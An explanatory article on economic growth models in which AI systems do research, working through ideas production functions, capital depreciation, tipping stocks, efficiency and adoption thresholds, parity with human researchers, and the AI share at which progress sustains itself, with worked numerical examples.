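# When AI research labour reaches a critical mass: thresholds and crossing dates in growth models

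## How does a growth model represent research done by AI?

A growth model is a small set of equations that traces how an economy's output, machines and technical knowledge change over time. A recent group of models represents AI systems, rather than people, doing the research that growth depends on. In some of these models, little changes until the stock of AI hardware and systems, or the share of research that AI does, reaches a level called the critical mass, beyond which progress behaves differently. The crossing date is when the stock or share first reaches that level. Even if a model has the right level, its date can be badly wrong, because the date also depends on how fast people buy hardware and how fast it wears out.

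Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on the share of its research and development work that AI does on its own, with only broad human oversight. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. The models that economists apply to this trend mostly use two equations, one for knowledge and one for capital, both of which predate modern AI.

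### The ideas production function

The ideas production function relates the flow of new ideas to research effort and to the knowledge that researchers start from:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^φ

Here A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the amount that researchers add to it per year, R is research effort (for now, the number of researchers) and θ is a constant that sets the units. A stands for productivity in ordinary growth theory, but often for something narrower in work on AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

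The two exponents are elasticities. Each gives the percentage change in the flow of ideas when one input rises by one percent and the other stays fixed. The exponent λ is the research returns. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas a year. With λ = 0.75, the value in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they produce 2^0.75 = 1.68 times as many, and ten times as many researchers produce only 5.6 times as many. The shortfall represents duplicated work and the difficulty of coordinating many researchers. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect, a term used in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024).

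The exponent φ, the knowledge spillover, is harder to interpret because it acts on the flow of new ideas, while most people think in growth rates. Suppose the stock of knowledge doubles while the number of researchers stays constant. If φ = 0, old discoveries neither help nor hinder research, so researchers add the same absolute amount each year and the growth rate halves. If φ = 0.5, the flow rises 1.41 times, but the growth rate still falls to 71% of its old value. The flow keeps pace with the stock only if φ = 1. If φ = −2, the flow falls to a quarter of its old value and the growth rate to an eighth. The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" therefore covers every φ below 1, including values at which old knowledge helps new research a good deal.

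Paul Romer's 1990 model set φ = 1, which lets a constant number of researchers sustain constant growth forever. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that such models predict faster growth in economies with more research effort, which the record of the industrial countries does not show. The modified model, with φ below 1, is called semi-endogenous because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. From later data, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, infers a φ of about −2 for the US economy as a whole, if λ is 1. For the density of transistors on computer chips, the estimate is near 0.8. Even with φ this close to 1, doubling the density took 18 times as much research effort at the end of the period as in the early 1970s.

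These estimates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that the best-known study, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, identifies only the ratio of λ to 1 − φ, so both could be small or both large. Almeida and colleagues report a conflicting estimate from Klüppel and Knott, who measured research productivity directly and put φ between 1.02 and 1.24. Taken alone, a φ in that range implies that a fixed number of researchers would produce accelerating growth, which is hard to reconcile with more than a century of steady growth in the United States. Klüppel and Knott suggest that firms have become worse at organising research, which would hide the effect. Most of the AI literature follows Jones in taking φ to be below 1.

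The long-run growth rate takes three lines to derive. Dividing the ideas production function by A gives the growth rate of knowledge:

g = θ × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the term R^λ grows at λn. If knowledge grows at rate g, the term A^(φ − 1) shrinks at (1 − φ)g. For g to hold steady these two movements must cancel, so λn = (1 − φ)g, and therefore

g = λn / (1 − φ)

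*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines λ = 0.75 with φ = −1.4 and puts past growth in research effort at about 4% a year. The formula then gives knowledge growth of 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25% a year. This rate doesn't depend on the constant θ or the number of researchers. If a government doubles its research workforce once and then lets it grow at 4% as before, knowledge grows faster for a while, but its growth rate eventually returns to 1.25%. If the workforce stops growing, g falls towards zero, so in this model only a growing research workforce can sustain growth indefinitely.

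### Capital as a stock that wears out

The second equation, the law of motion of capital, describes how a stock of machines changes:

dM/dt = I − δM

M is a stock, an amount measured at a moment, such as the servers in a building on 1 January. Investment I and losses δM are flows, which are amounts per year. The depreciation rate δ is the fraction of the stock that fails, is retired or becomes obsolete in a year.

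Consider a company that starts with no servers, buys 100 every year and loses a fifth of its existing stock each year. At successive year-ends it owns 100, 180, 244 and 295 servers, and after ten years 446. Net investment (purchases minus losses) shrinks every year because a larger stock loses more machines. At 500 servers the annual loss is 100, so purchases only replace losses and growth stops. In general the stock levels off at I/δ, annual purchases divided by the loss rate. A company that began with 800 servers and bought 100 a year would shrink toward the same 500. Robert Solow built his model of economic growth on this equation, and Mankiw notes that an economy in the model also approaches a steady state in the long run, wherever it began.

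The ceiling exists only while investment is constant. Trammell and Korinek consider machines that make machines, so that investment rises with the stock. For example, a dollar of machinery might yield 50 cents of output a year, of which its owners reinvest a fifth, or 10 cents. If 5 cents' worth of the machinery wears out each year, the stock grows by 5% a year and never levels off.

### AI workers as capital that does research

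In the standard models the two equations govern different things. Machines accumulate through saving, while researchers come from the population. A rich country can move a larger share of its people into laboratories, and the United States has done so for decades, but that share cannot pass 100%, and no amount of spare output buys an additional adult with a doctorate. An AI system that does research breaks the separation, because money buys the hardware it runs on. Research effort becomes

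R = H + qM

where H is the number of human researchers, M is AI capital, the stock of hardware and systems that runs AI workers, and q is its efficiency, the number of human-researcher equivalents that one unit of AI capital supplies. The product qM is AI research labour.

If there are 10,000 human researchers and 1,000 units of AI capital, with q = 2, research effort is 12,000 and AI supplies a sixth of it. Doubling the AI capital raises effort to 14,000 and, with λ = 0.75, increases the flow of ideas by only 12%. If there are 100,000 units of AI capital to begin with, doubling them raises effort from 210,000 to 410,000 and the flow of ideas by 65%. The same proportional investment has a much larger effect once AI does most of the research. At that stage, the growth rate of AI research labour also replaces n in the long-run formula. If q stays fixed and M grows by 30% a year, the long-run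 growth rate is 9.4%, compared with 1.25% before, for the same λ and φ.

An early equation for AI labour of this kind comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. It concerns workers in the whole economy, not only in research, but the structure carries over:

dL/dt = s × f × Y / c − δ × L

The model treats digital workers like capital. Each year, investment adds sfY/c of them to the stock of workers, L, and depreciation removes a fraction of the stock. Here Y is annual output, s is the fraction of output saved and invested, f is the fraction of that investment that goes to AI, and c is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does the work of one person. Output of $29 trillion, roughly that of the United States in 2024, with s = 0.2, f = 0.1 and c = $15,000, buys about 39 million digital workers a year. If investment stayed flat and depreciation were 30%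 a year, their number would level off near 129 million, compared with a US labour force of 165 million. In the full model, investment grows because the new workers raise Y, which pays for more workers.

Erdil and Besiroglu reach their figure of $15,000 per worker by dividing an estimate of the human brain's computation, 10^15 operations per second, by the computation that a dollar buys. They find that an economy that saves at least 20% of its output then grows by more than 30% a year, even without technical progress. That result treats depreciation as negligible. If depreciation is about 30% a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40%. The required rate also depends on whether the cost per worker includes electricity. Their inputs (a $30,000 chip that runs for three years at 40% of its capacity, with a $30,000 energy bill) work out to about 0.6 of a chip per worker, or $18,000 for hardware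 and another $18,000 for electricity. The $15,000 figure is therefore closer to the price of the hardware than to the full cost. At $36,000, the required saving rate is about 37% even without depreciation. If the brain needs ten times the computation, which they also consider, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

Nobody knows q well. Chan and colleagues start from tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. They estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day and that a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000, which gives 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. Trammell and Korinek start from the brain instead and estimate that all the Nvidia chips in the world in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. The two central figures cannot both be right, because one company's chips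 can hardly run twice as many researchers as nearly all the world's chips. Both estimates also assume software that can match a skilled researcher using this much computing power.

The formula R = H + qM also assumes that human and AI researchers are interchangeable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows that this holds only if the share of research tasks AI can do is at least as large as its share of total research effort. Below that level, the tasks that only people can do limit total research. In the paper's example, AI must be able to do about 17% of tasks when there are 1,000 units of AI capital, and 95% when there are 100,000. Simple addition is therefore a mild assumption while AI contributes a small part of the effort, but a demanding one later, at the stage most of the dramatic results describe.

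Efficiency need not stay fixed either. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the common move in this literature: let A measure the efficiency of AI software, so that AI labour equals computing power C times A. With AI doing all the research, substituting CA for R gives

dA/dt = θ × C^λ × A^(λ + φ)

Knowledge now enters the model twice, as the base for new discoveries and as a larger workforce. If λ + φ is above 1, growth accelerates even with fixed hardware. This is equivalent to the returns ratio r = λ/(1 − φ) exceeding 1, and whether it does is an empirical question. Ord adds that a model of this type describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, since each AI researcher becomes cheaper to run but no more intelligent.

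### Why economists treat this as a fundamental change

Computers, electricity and cars changed daily life, but trend growth in rich countries stayed at about 2% per person a year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI should be different because it can substitute for labour. Labour is as important as any other input to production, and it is the only input of that importance that is "non-accumulable", meaning that an economy cannot expand it by reinvesting its output. Earlier inventions made workers more productive but left labour non-accumulable. With AI that substitutes for workers, output can be spent on AI workers, who find ideas that raise output further. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call this an economic feedback loop and distinguish it from the technological one, in which research and automation in one field make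 research in others more productive.

Having AI do the research changes the structure of a growth model, but the effect on long-run growth can be modest. Trammell and Korinek work through a case in which capital takes over research while the production of goods still needs people. The capital stock then grows in line with output, which rises with both knowledge and population, so research effort grows at n + g instead of n. Long-run growth is then g = λn/(1 − φ − λ). With their preferred ratio of one third for λ/(1 − φ) and population growth of 1%, it rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. They expect a period of much faster progress on the way, while investment in AI researchers rises rapidly. Almeida and colleagues, who simulated three models on US data, are more sceptical and conclude that AI on its own may not be enough to keep speeding up the production of ideas. I think the disagreement is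 mostly about parameters, since neither side disputes that research labour behaves differently when investment can buy more of it.

### Notation

These papers use the same symbols for different quantities, especially β. Depending on the paper, β can be the rate at which ideas get harder to find, the weight of capital or of labour in producing goods, or the compute exponent, which measures how strongly the efficiency of AI researchers rises with accumulated computing power.

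| Source | Symbol there | Meaning | Symbol from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones (2021), Chan and colleagues, Trammell and Korinek, Ord | β | rate at which ideas get harder to find | 1 − φ |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | φ | rate at which ideas get harder to find | 1 − φ |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | β | exponent on capital in output | none |
| Almeida and colleagues | β | exponent on labour in output | none |
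| Ord | r | exponent on A after substitution | λ + φ |
| Ord | δ | productivity per researcher | θ |
| Trammell and Korinek | d | depreciation rate | δ |

The two versions of r are easy to confuse because both equal 1 at the point where acceleration starts. Their values differ elsewhere. With λ = 0.75 and φ = −1.4, for example, the returns ratio is 0.31 and Ord's exponent is −0.65. From here on, r always means λ/(1 − φ), δ means depreciation, and b is the compute exponent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one research input replaces another. Each use of AI capital M needs a stated unit, whether computing power, dollars or worker equivalents, because the unit affects δ as well as M. For example, a five-year-old chip that still runs has lost most of its resale value but none of its computing power, so δ is higher when M is measured in dollars.

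## What does a critical mass of AI capital mean?

Economists use "critical mass" and "threshold" for at least four different points in the accumulation of AI capital. A tipping stock is the level above which AI capital's earnings fund its further growth and below which it wears away. An efficiency threshold is the level at which each AI worker becomes fully productive. An adoption threshold is the point at which companies first find it worthwhile to build machines that replace workers, and parity is the point at which AI does as much research as people do. AI capital grows faster and faster beyond a tipping stock, but AI research labour grows more slowly beyond an efficiency threshold.

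### A tipping stock

Suppose the owners of AI capital reinvest a constant fraction of what it produces. The law of motion of capital then becomes

dM/dt = sB × M^θ − δM

Here M is AI capital in dollars, s is the saving rate (the fraction of output that the owners reinvest) and B is productivity. The exponent θ, which has nothing to do with the constant θ in the ideas production function, measures returns to scale. With θ = 1, twice as much AI capital produces twice as much output. With θ above 1, it produces more than twice as much. Dividing the equation by M gives the growth rate of the stock:

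g_M = sB × M^(θ − 1) − δ

If θ is above 1, the first term rises with M, so a larger stock grows faster. Growth is zero where that term equals δ, which happens at

M̂ = (δ/(sB))^(1/(θ − 1))

The stock decays when it is below the tipping stock, M̂, because losses exceed purchases, and grows when it is above M̂, where purchases exceed losses by a widening margin. A stock of exactly M̂ would stay there, but even a small disturbance would start it growing or decaying, so economists call M̂ an unstable steady state.

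For example, let s = 0.2, B = 0.05, θ = 1.5 and δ = 0.2, with M in billions of dollars. The tipping stock is then 20² = $400 billion. An industry with $300 billion of AI capital produces $260 billion a year, reinvests $52 billion and loses $60 billion. After 20 years it has $87 billion. An industry that starts with $500 billion reinvests $112 billion in the first year and loses $100 billion. It has $787 billion after ten years and $8.3 trillion after 20. After about 22 and a half years the equation gives an infinite stock, which is called a finite-time blow-up. The equation stops being usable some time before then.

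The same formula gives a number when θ is below 1, but its meaning reverses. The table shows annual net investment, in billions of dollars, for three values of θ. In each row, s and δ are both 0.2, and B takes a value that keeps the amounts comparable.

| θ | B | Stock of $300 billion | Stock of $400 billion | Stock of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | +9 | 0 | −11 |
| 1 | 1.25 | +15 | +20 | +25 |
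| 1.5 | 0.05 | −8 | 0 | +12 |

With θ = 0.5, the stock approaches $400 billion whether it starts above or below that level, just as the company that buys 100 servers a year approaches 500. There is no level beyond which growth takes off.

With θ = 1, M drops out of the growth rate, which becomes g_M = sB − δ. AI capital then grows if the saving rate times output per unit of capital exceeds depreciation, whether the industry has $1 million of it or $1 trillion, so no accumulated amount can count as a critical mass. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, uses this equation for an economy in which machines do every task. The central growth rate, 18% a year, comes from a published scenario by Korinek and Suh. In that scenario, a dollar of machinery yields 50 cents of output a year, owners invest 56% of output, and 10% of the capital wears out each year (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18).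 If owners invested only 20%, growth would be zero. A 25% investment share and 5% depreciation also give 18%, but only if a dollar of machinery yields 92 cents a year. Latham-Proença offers no estimate of that yield for a fully automated economy and treats the 18% as a benchmark.

Constant returns to capital are a natural assumption once machines can replace people. Ordinary machines run into diminishing returns because each worker can use only so many, and automation removes that limit. Ikeshita, Uchida and Nakamura, in *Automation and Economic Growth in a Task-based Neoclassical Growth Model*, find that output becomes proportional to capital if producers automate tasks smoothly as capital accumulates. A tipping stock requires more than constant returns, such as each unit of AI capital becoming more productive as the stock grows.

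Even if θ is above 1, the tipping stock M̂ is hard to estimate, because the exponent 1/(θ − 1) magnifies any error in the other inputs. A 10% increase in the depreciation rate raises the tipping stock by 21% when θ = 1.5 and by 159% when θ = 1.1.

The formula also assumes constant productivity, but hardware and software keep improving, so an industry that starts below the tipping stock may still begin to grow later. If B rises by 5% a year in the example above, the tipping stock M̂ falls by about 9% a year. The industry with $300 billion then shrinks for only three and a half years. By then, both its stock and M̂ have fallen to about $286 billion, and growth begins.

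A more serious objection is that the equation funds the replacement of AI capital only from the income that capital earns, whereas real AI companies also raise money from outside investors. In the example, reinvestment falls short of depreciation by at most about $12 billion a year, when the stock is about $178 billion. Steady outside investment above that amount would remove the trap and let an industry grow from nothing past $400 billion, although very slowly if the investment were barely enough. A tipping stock therefore depends on how companies finance AI capital as well as on the capital itself.

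### The big push and poverty traps

Development economists worked out the theory behind tipping stocks to explain why some countries industrialise and others stay poor. The theory goes back to Rosenstein-Rodan's *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe* (1943), which economists often call a birth certificate of development economics (Alacevich, 2019). Its central idea, later known as the big push, is that many industries may be able to modernise together at a profit even though none could break even alone, because each creates income that its workers and owners spend on the others' products.

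Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1988), in *Industrialization and the Big Push*, turned the idea into a set of models and found that it needs stronger conditions than the early writers had assumed. In their simplest model, small workshops make every good, and each worker produces one unit, which sells for 1. One firm in each industry can build a factory, which needs a fixed number of workers as overhead but produces more than one unit for each additional worker.

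Suppose each industry has 100 workers, and a factory needs 60 workers as overhead, after which each additional worker makes two units. A lone factory sells 100 units, for which it needs 110 workers, and loses 10. If every industry builds a factory, only 40 workers per industry are left for production. They make 80 units, and each factory loses 20. Coordination increases the loss because each unprofitable factory leaves customers with less to spend. Murphy and colleagues show that when profits are the only link between industries, either every firm wants to industrialise or none does, so a coordinated push achieves nothing.

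The result changes if factories have to pay more than workshops to attract workers. If the factory wage is 1.2 and the overhead is 36 workers, a lone factory needs 86 workers, pays them 103.2 and sells 100 units, so it loses 3.2. If every industry builds a factory, the remaining 64 workers per industry make 128 units, the wage bill is 120 and each factory earns 8. A factory now helps other industries even if it loses money, because its workers have more to spend. An economy with the same people and technology can therefore either stay with workshops or industrialise, and economists call these self-consistent outcomes multiple equilibria.

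A shared railway can have the same effect. It has a large fixed cost, and each factory that uses it brings its construction closer to being profitable, which helps the other factories. Murphy and colleagues point out that this mechanism works even in a country fully open to trade, whereas the wage mechanism depends on firms selling mainly at home. The railway seems the better analogy for AI capital, since AI companies can sell their services worldwide but share power grids and chip factories.

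A big push depends on how many firms invest at the same time, while a tipping stock depends on what an economy has already accumulated. Azariadis and Drazen (1990), in *Threshold Externalities in Economic Development*, built a growth model with a tipping stock, in which the accumulation of skills has increasing returns for society as a whole. Economies with the same technology can then settle at different long-run levels. Ciccone and Matsuyama (1996) used the term "critical mass" for the inherited number of specialist firms above which an economy keeps adding more and grows richer. If the problem is coordination, a credible announcement that everyone will invest can be enough, but an economy below a tipping stock needs actual investment, whatever people expect.

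### An efficiency threshold

*Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* defines its critical mass differently, by how much research each unit of AI capital does. In *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth*, the efficiency of AI capital, in human-researcher equivalents per unit, is

q = q̄ × C^b × min(1, M/M*)

Here C is accumulated computing power, b is the compute exponent, M* is the stock threshold and q̄ is a constant. Because min(1, M/M*) is the smaller of 1 and M/M*, AI capital works at a tenth of full efficiency when the stock is a tenth of the threshold, and at full efficiency when the stock is at or above M*.

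Multiplying efficiency by the stock gives AI research labour. With C constant and equal to 1,

- below M*, qM = q̄ × M²/M*
- above M*, qM = q̄ × M

Suppose the threshold is 1,000 units and q̄ = 1. Then 100 units of AI capital do the work of 10 researchers, 200 units do the work of 40, and 500 units do the work of 250. At the threshold, 1,000 units do the work of 1,000 researchers, and 2,000 units do the work of 2,000. Doubling the stock from 100 to 200 units therefore quadruples AI research labour, while doubling the stock from 1,000 to 2,000 only doubles AI research labour.

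AI research labour grows more slowly once AI capital passes M*, because the increasing returns to AI capital end there, but the amount of research labour does not jump. If AI capital grows by 20% a year, AI research labour grows by 44% a year below the threshold (1.2² = 1.44) and by 20% above it. If AI does all the research and the research returns λ are 0.75, the flow of new ideas, for a given stock of knowledge, grows by 31% a year below the threshold and by 15% above it.

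Efficiency climbs gradually up to M* and the climb ends there, although "full efficiency" sounds like the start of something. The calibration appendix describes the crossing as a "discrete regime shift" and the transition as something that emerges from the model, but the only abrupt change is the end of the climb, which the modellers imposed by writing the min function. They also chose the value of M* to fit a plausible crossing date, since nobody has observed a jump in capability from which to measure it. Growing computing power can still raise efficiency through C^b after the crossing, as it can before.

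Efficiency may rise with scale at first. A company with few chips, for instance, can't run large experiments or train specialised models for each research task. It is harder to see why these gains would be exactly proportional to the stock and then stop all at once. A curve that flattens gradually would be more plausible, and it would have no definite crossing date.

One economy can have both a tipping stock and an efficiency threshold, at different levels. Suppose AI capital pays for its own expansion, M* is again 1,000 units, and owners reinvest an amount equal to 0.5 units of new capital a year for each researcher's worth of AI labour. Depreciation is 20%. Below the efficiency threshold the equation is

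dM/dt = 0.5 × M²/1,000 − 0.2M

which has a tipping stock at 400 units. A smaller stock decays. Between 400 and 1,000 units the growth rate climbs from zero to 30% a year, and above 1,000 units it stays at 30%. The runaway growth of the tipping-stock model therefore ends at the efficiency threshold, where θ falls from 2 to 1, and there is no finite-time blow-up. An observer who knew only that the "critical mass" was 1,000 units would miss the more important line at 400.

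The published model has no such lower line, because a share of the whole economy's output pays for AI capital. People and ordinary machines produce most of that output at first, so a small stock of AI capital can keep growing even if it earns little.

### An adoption threshold

A company that can buy either ordinary machines or machines that replace workers (automation capital) will choose whichever earns more. When capital is scarce and wages are low, ordinary machines earn more, so no company builds automation capital. Prettner (2017), in *A Note on the Implications of Automation for Economic Growth*, put both types of capital into a standard growth model and showed that automation can sustain growth without technical progress. Heer and Irmen (2019), in *Automation, Economic Growth, and the Labor Share*, objected that savers treat the two types as interchangeable stores of value, so both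 must earn the same return. This condition creates the threshold, because savers buy no automation capital while it would earn less than ordinary capital.

A common way to write such an economy is

Y = K^α × (L + M)^(1 − α)

where Y is output, K is ordinary capital, L is the number of workers and M is automation capital, counted in worker equivalents. An additional unit of K earns αY/K, and an additional unit of M earns (1 − α)Y/(L + M). Before anyone has built automation capital M is zero, so the first unit pays once

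K/L ≥ α/(1 − α)

With α = 1/3, the right-hand side is 0.5. If machines that each do one person's work cost $100,000 apiece, companies start buying them when ordinary capital passes $50,000 per worker.

*Automation and Growth in the Solow Model* (Sriket, 2026) analyses a threshold of this kind and finds three possible outcomes, depending on the saving rate and other parameters. The economy may level off without any automation, level off with a mixture of the two types of capital, or grow without limit. The equations above give an example of each, with depreciation at 15% a year, a constant population, and all capital measured in units that cost as much as one automated worker.

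- With a saving rate of 8%, capital levels off at 0.39 units per worker. This is below the threshold of 0.5, so automation never begins.
- With a saving rate of 20%, the economy crosses the threshold and levels off at 2.4 units per worker, of which about 1.3 are automation capital.
- With a saving rate of 40%, it crosses the threshold and keeps growing, at a long-run rate of about 6% a year.

An economy with a saving rate below 9.4% does not reach the adoption threshold of 0.5 units per worker. Between 9.4% and 28.3%, it automates but eventually stops growing, and above 28.3% it keeps growing. The saving rate does not change the threshold itself. Above the threshold, output rises in proportion to total capital plus the workforce, so each extra unit of capital adds the same amount of output, and the condition on rates determines whether growth continues. Widespread automation is therefore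 weak evidence that growth will continue, because it also occurs in economies where growth later stops, such as one that saves 20%.

This kind of crossing should show up in wages. More capital per worker raises wages up to the threshold, but beyond it, additional capital takes the form of machines that compete with workers. In the example, the wage then stays at the level it had reached at the crossing. *Disrupted Development and the Future of Inequality in the Age of Automation* quotes Anthony Atkinson and François Bourguignon, who described the same pattern in words. They wrote that the ordinary growth model applies at first, but "beyond a certain point" wage-earners stop gaining while capital's share of income rises.

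Adoption can also begin because machines become cheaper. In Latham-Proença's model, a company automates a task once a machine does it at a lower cost per unit of output than a person. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns but also processes fewer accounts, so the gap in cost per account is much smaller than 30 to 1. If a machine costs eight times as much as a person for the same output and its cost halves every three years, companies automate the task after nine years. Each task has its own date, and the share of tasks that machines do follows a smooth S-shaped curve. A single crossing date for the whole economy would be a convention, such as the date when machines do half of the tasks.

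Suzusho (2026), in *AI Investment and Economic Growth*, attaches the threshold to investment instead of the stock. An entrepreneur invests a share x of output in AI, and technology improves only if x exceeds a minimum k:

A₂ = A₁ × (1 + e(x − k)) if x ≥ k, and A₂ = A₁ otherwise

A₁ and A₂ are the technology levels in the two periods of the entrepreneur's life, and e is the effectiveness of AI investment (Suzusho writes α for x and η for e). The minimum represents the data systems, regulatory compliance and reorganisation that a company has to pay for before AI brings any benefit. Workers decide how much of the first period to spend on education, and skills are worth more to them if they expect better technology in the second. AI investment also earns a higher return when workers have more skills.

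The following example, which satisfies Suzusho's equations, shows how both high and low investment can be self-fulfilling. A worker who spends no time on education produces 100 units in the first period. In this example, k is 10%, entrepreneurs invest either 30% or nothing, and the investment raises technology by 14%.

If workers expect no AI investment, they spend 25% of the first period on education. Output is then 75 units in the first period and 150 in the second. AI investment would cost 22.5 units and add 21, so entrepreneurs do not invest, as the workers expected. If workers do expect AI investment, they spend 32.5% of the first period on education. Investment then costs 20.3 units and adds 22.0, so entrepreneurs invest, which again confirms the workers' expectation. The technology and initial skills are the same in both cases. The logic is that of the big push, but with expectations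 playing the role of demand between industries.

Investing the minimum share k is not enough to make a profit. In the example, an entrepreneur who invests exactly k, or 10% of output, bears the whole cost and gets no improvement. Investment breaks even at about 26% of output, even with the better-educated workers. Suzusho states the condition for the high-growth outcome at an investment of exactly k, but the paper's profit equation always gives a loss there, so the condition makes sense only at a larger investment share.

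A theory built on k is also hard to test. Suzusho acknowledges that k is difficult to measure because it covers institutional and organisational barriers as well as money. The paper's examples include poor countries with a high k and slow growth, Japan with a low k and slow growth, and the United States and China with a high k and fast growth. Other parameters explain the exceptions, but a threshold compatible with all of these cases predicts little by itself. Because k is a share of output, it is also a flow, so a company can't reach it by accumulating AI capital over many years.

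### Parity with human research

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines parity as the point at which AI contributes as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. In the notation used for research effort, this means qM = H, or an AI share of one half. Parity therefore doubles research effort, which multiplies the flow of ideas by only 1.68 if λ = 0.75.

Parity is a milestone, and nothing in the equations changes there. The proofs for *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* include the formula that shows why. With constant efficiency q, total research effort R grows at the rate

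g_R = (1 − ψ) × n + ψ × g_M

where ψ is the AI share of research effort, n is the growth rate of human researchers and g_M is that of AI capital. If q changes too, the growth rate of AI research labour takes the place of g_M. The result is a weighted average, and it moves smoothly as ψ rises from 0 to 1.

Under the trends in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the transition is fast but still smooth. AI models become roughly ten times as efficient each year, and the computing power available to run them grows 2.5-fold, so AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human effort. At these rates, when AI does 1% of research, total research effort grows by 28% over the following year, seven times the human rate. It grows 3.4-fold when AI does 10%, 13-fold when AI does half and 23-fold when AI does 90%. The AI share takes about 17 months to rise from 1% to 50%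 and about another 17 months to reach 99%. If AI effort grew by only 30% a year, each of these stages would take about 21 years.

The AI share rises fastest at parity, so parity is a reasonable date for the middle of the transition, but reaching it has no effect on what comes next. If AI effort stopped growing on that day, the growth rate of total research effort would drop at once to 2% a year, half the rate of human effort alone. It would then climb slowly back towards 4% as human researchers regained their share. The dramatic forecasts for the years after parity come from assuming that AI effort keeps growing quickly. Even the paper's conservative scenario has it growing fivefold a year for a decade, which multiplies it by about ten million.

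In some models, progress begins to sustain itself once AI's share of research reaches a threshold. That threshold depends on research returns and knowledge spillovers, and need not be one half.

### Predictions on either side of each line

| Threshold | Position of the line | Below the line | Above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping stock (θ above 1) | M̂ = (δ/(sB))^(1/(θ − 1)) | AI capital decays unless outside money supports it | AI capital grows at a rising rate |
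| Efficiency threshold | M = M* | AI research labour rises with the square of AI capital | AI research labour rises in proportion to AI capital |
| Adoption threshold, equal returns | K/L = α/(1 − α) | No automation capital; wages rise as capital accumulates | Automation capital accumulates; wages stay flat; growth continues only if saving is high enough |
| Adoption threshold, minimum investment | A break-even investment share above k, which depends on expectations | Entrepreneurs do not invest in AI and technology stands still | Entrepreneurs invest in AI and technology improves |
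| Parity | qM = H | People do most of the research | AI does most of the research, under the same equations |

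## How much of research must AI do before progress sustains itself?

Progress in a growth model sustains itself when new knowledge raises the growth rate of knowledge without any growth in outside inputs such as population. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In one published model, it begins once AI supplies a certain fraction of research effort, the share threshold ψ*. The threshold is about 93% with that model's parameters, but slightly weaker knowledge spillovers push it above 100%, which means no amount of automation is enough. Most other models have no critical share. In those models, whether progress sustains itself depends on how strongly the results of research feed back into research, and most of the recent evidence is about the strength of this feedback.

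### Deriving the share threshold

The proofs for *Automation Thresholds and Regime Transitions in AI-Driven Economic Growth* start from the growth rate of knowledge:

g = θ × R^λ × A^(φ − 1)

If research effort R grows at the rate g_R, the proportional change in g is

(dg/dt)/g = λg_R − (1 − φ)g

As in the discussion of parity, g_R is the average of the growth rates of human researchers (n) and AI research labour, weighted by their shares of effort, 1 − ψ and ψ.

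To find the growth rate of AI research labour, the model assumes that the economy spends a constant share of its output on AI and that output grows in step with knowledge. AI capital M (in dollars) and accumulated computing power C then both grow at roughly g. Efficiency is proportional to C^b, where b is the compute exponent, so it grows at bg. Together they make AI research labour grow at (1 + b)g, which gives

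g_R = (1 − ψ)n + ψ(1 + b)g

Substituting this into the equation above and multiplying by g gives

dg/dt = λ(1 − ψ)n × g + [λψ(1 + b) − (1 − φ)] × g²

The published version divides the whole right-hand side by 1 − φ, which looks like a slip. The division changes the speed of the process but not the threshold.

The first term is the contribution of a growing human workforce. The second term contains the feedback, and because it depends on g² it dominates once growth is fast. If the square bracket is negative, fast growth slows down. If it is positive, growth speeds up, and the faster it is the more it speeds up. The bracket is zero at

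ψ* = (1 − φ)/(λ(1 + b))

With λ = φ = 0.5 and b = 0.08, the threshold is 0.5/0.54, or about 93%.

If the AI share stays fixed below the threshold and the number of human researchers grows by 1% a year, knowledge growth settles at a constant rate. That rate is 1% a year if AI does none of the research, 1.1% if it does half, 1.5% if it does 80% and 3.6% if it does 90%. Above 93%, growth never settles and keeps accelerating, though slowly at first. Even if AI does all the research, the bracket is only 0.04, so growth that starts at 5% a year reaches 6.25% after a century.

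### When the threshold is above 100%

The formula is easier to read with the returns ratio r = λ/(1 − φ), because it becomes

ψ* = 1/(r(1 + b))

The table applies it to parameter values from earlier in this account and to one small variation, with b = 0.08 throughout.

| Parameters | r | ψ* |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density (λ = 1, φ = 0.8) | 5 | 19% |
| Published baseline (λ = 0.5, φ = 0.5) | 1 | 93% |
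| Slightly weaker spillovers (λ = 0.5, φ = 0.45) | 0.91 | 102% |
| US economy as a whole (λ = 1, φ = −2) | 0.33 | 278% |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (λ = 0.75, φ = −1.4) | 0.31 | 296% |

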